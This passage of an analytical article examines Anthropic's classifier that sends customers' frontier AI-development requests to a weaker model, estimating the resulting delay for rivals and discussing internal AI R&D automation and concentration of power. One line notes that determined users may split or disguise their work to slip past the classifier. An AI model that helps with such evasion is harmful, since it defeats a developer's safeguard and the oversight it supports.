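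| Train a four-legged robot to move (highest score) | 29.54 | 24.73 |
| Build a compiler, which translates code for a computer to run (complex tests passed) | 85.3% | 70.4% |

Most of the differences are modest, but on the compiler task Mythos 5 failed half as many of the complex tests. Anthropic ran all five tasks itself. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI automates research in practice.

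METR's outside test suggests the gap is larger on the hardest work. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. If a flagged task were that hard, Opus might be no help, and the engineers would have to do it themselves. METR's published summary gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

All these results date from June. Opus 5, which probably answers flagged requests now, came out later and is presumably a better substitute than Opus 4.8. Anthropic trained limits into Fable 5.2 that hold it to about the level of Opus 5.5 on kernels, so a classifier on Fable 5.2 would withhold little extra help with kernels.

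### Models from other developers

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), includes chess-style ratings from the Arena Leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's top model had 1,503 points, followed by xAI's with 1,495, Google's with 1,494 and OpenAI's with 1,481. Alibaba's had 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424.

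Under the usual chess formula, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons. Anthropic's lead of 22 points over OpenAI means that it should win about 53% of them. Against DeepSeek, 79 points behind, it should win about 61%. For general questions, then, people often preferred the substitute.

These ratings don't measure engineering help, because voters can judge a short answer but few will test a distributed training system. The ratings also predate Fable 5. Its launch may have widened Anthropic's lead for a while, and rivals have since released stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, reached the company's own High threshold for speeding up AI research. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models, but a company willing to ignore Anthropic's terms would probably ignore OpenAI's too.

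Open-weight models matter most in the long run because a company can run one on its own computers, where no outside developer can monitor its requests, suspend its account or add a classifier. Stanford HAI found that in March the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Again, these percentages come from general performance ratings. They can't be converted into months of delay, and a small difference in ratings could hide a large difference in performance on difficult engineering.

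If open-weight models eventually match Fable 5, Anthropic can continue to slow others only by releasing better models and restricting those too.

### Human engineers

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

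The survey compares a strong model with no model, so it would measure a rival's loss only if the rival's engineers had no other AI to use. If they lost access to a model that quadrupled their output and switched to one that tripled it, their output would fall by a quarter.

A company could also replace a model's help with more staff. If the model lets ten engineers each do the work of four, the company would need forty engineers without it, but people who have built frontier training systems are scarce. Simpler work is easier to move between people and models. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that around a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers said in April that they were hiring less because of AI. The share of juniors among its new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. But a weaker model can probably do much of this junior-level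 work too, so the restriction matters more for tasks that need experienced engineers.

### From one task to a whole project

The quality of the substitute affects how long a project takes. In an invented example, a project would take 100 days with unrestricted use of Fable, including 20 days of work the classifier flags. Fable makes the flagged work three times as fast as it would be without AI, so unaided engineers would need 60 days for it. The best substitute makes it only twice as fast, so it takes 30 days. The other 80 days don't change, so the project takes 110 days, or 10% longer.

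If f is the share of the project's time spent on flagged work, r is the speed-up from the restricted model and s is the speed-up from the substitute, the proportional delay is

f × (r ÷ s − 1) = 0.2 × (3 ÷ 2 − 1) = 0.1.

The next table changes only the substitute:

| Speed-up from the substitute | Days of flagged work | Days for the whole project | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 | 100 | None |
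| 2.5 times | 24 | 104 | 4% |
| 2 times | 30 | 110 | 10% |
| 1.5 times | 40 | 120 | 20% |
| None | 60 | 140 | 40% |

Fable is equally capable in every row, but a rival with an equally good internal model would lose no time, while a company that had planned to rely on Fable and had no good alternative could lose up to 40 days. The restriction therefore delays developers most when they can afford to train a large model but don't yet have a strong one to help them. These may be careless newcomers or public research institutes.

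Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of a real project the classifier would flag. The share could be far above 20% for a team that builds only distributed training systems, and close to zero for one that prepares data. Determined users may divide or disguise their work, which would reduce the delay.

The example assumes that the flagged work determines when the project finishes. A team might instead do that work while it waits for chips to arrive, in which case a 10-day delay wouldn't push back the finish date. The same delay would be expensive if thousands of chips sat idle until the software was ready.

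Speeding up one part of a process helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If 60% of the work becomes four times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job takes 0.6 ÷ 4 + 0.4 = 0.55 of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic ran into this when Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it.

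Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another bottleneck at Anthropic, where agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A slower agent may therefore delay the engineer little. But a less reliable agent needs more instructions and corrections, which take up the engineer's already scarce attention. The difference in speed could therefore understate the effect of a fallback to Opus if Opus makes more mistakes, and overstate it if Opus is only slower.

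### Anthropic's use of its own models

The safeguard restricts customers, but Anthropic keeps full use of its models for its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's measurements from August 2026, which use a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. At the lowest level, people do the work without AI. At "collaborates", AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the highest level, it works without anyone involved.

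Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and worked fully autonomously in none of it. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. The figures measure how staff and models divide the work, but not how much sooner it is finished.

METR's November estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times concerns overall progress. METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and had access to unreleased models' results, training information and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine news report that draws on the Associated Press, the figure compares how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 with their earlier pace, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to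 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Taken literally, that means AI alone made progress about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times as fast. This is well below the fourfold gain in output that staff reported in March. The two figures have different starting points, since the staff compared themselves with people who had no AI while METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier pace. Even so, the contrast fits the idea that faster individual work doesn't lead to equally fast progress.

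METR warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying that confidential details could help other AI developers. Anthropic restricts its customers' requests out of the same concern, and the removal makes it harder for the public to judge how far ahead the company is.

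In August, Anthropic's researchers also had the internal Model 2, which no customer could use. Mowshowitz describes a test in which models had to find the causes of problems at Anthropic that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would correspond to a model that could fully replace its research staff.

A customer whose request went to Opus was therefore two steps behind Anthropic's own engineers, at least in August. The classifier caused the step from Fable to Opus, but the step from Model 2 to Fable existed because Anthropic didn't release its best model. Withholding a model restricts people much more than a classifier does, because nobody outside Anthropic can use the model for any purpose.

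### Concentration of power

A developer that uses each model to build the next can turn a small lead into a larger one. Suppose Anthropic advances at 1.9 times its earlier pace, while a rival with full access to Fable advances at 1.5 times Anthropic's earlier pace. In a year, Anthropic makes 22.8 months of progress at the earlier pace and the rival makes 18, so the lead grows by 4.8 months. If the safeguard makes the rival's projects take 10% longer, the rival makes only 16.4 months of progress and the lead grows by 6.4. The safeguard adds 1.6 months to the lead, which is less than the 4.8 months added by the difference in pace but still substantial.

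In the August Risk Report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic warns that very rapid technological progress could change power structures within and between nations. Its example is an authoritarian government whose lead in AI reinforces itself and becomes a military advantage. A company could also gain power this way. *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which an organization of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Mowshowitz objects that the measures Anthropic plans for automated research don't address concentration of power.

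Defenders of the safeguard can reply that it is meant to reduce the number of developers who have this kind of help. Each additional developer of a dangerous model could lose control of it, fail to protect its weights or release it without adequate tests. If each company had an independent 2% chance of a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.6% with five companies and about 4% with two. Anthropic thinks a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

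This calculation treats all developers as equally careful and leaves out what a company might do with power that nobody can match. It also assumes that the restriction keeps some developers from building such models at all. A 10% delay would only postpone the higher risk, unless it gave regulators time to act or a careless company gave up. Companies with strong models of their own would hardly slow down, so the likely result is a small group of leading developers. That may reassure someone who fears a monopoly, but it doesn't reduce the risk from any careless developers already in the group.

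Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes between pacing by a single company, which puts safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and pacing by the whole field, which sets up processes to prevent a race to the bottom. The frontier-development safeguard is neither, because it leaves Anthropic's own speed unchanged and Anthropic's competitors had no say in it. Howard's proposal to restrict the leader's own use would limit concentration more directly, but it would also bring more developers to the frontier.

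Outside scrutiny could reduce the danger of a larger lead. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about as much access as its employees have. They could check how the company uses its models, but their checks wouldn't give anyone else abilities comparable to the company's.

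The case for letting Anthropic stay ahead is also stronger if it uses the extra time for safety work. According to Mint, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was about 12% in the AI-driven part of that research. These figures may understate the effort, since some safety research needs little computing power, but most of the computing power still appears to have gone to making models more capable.
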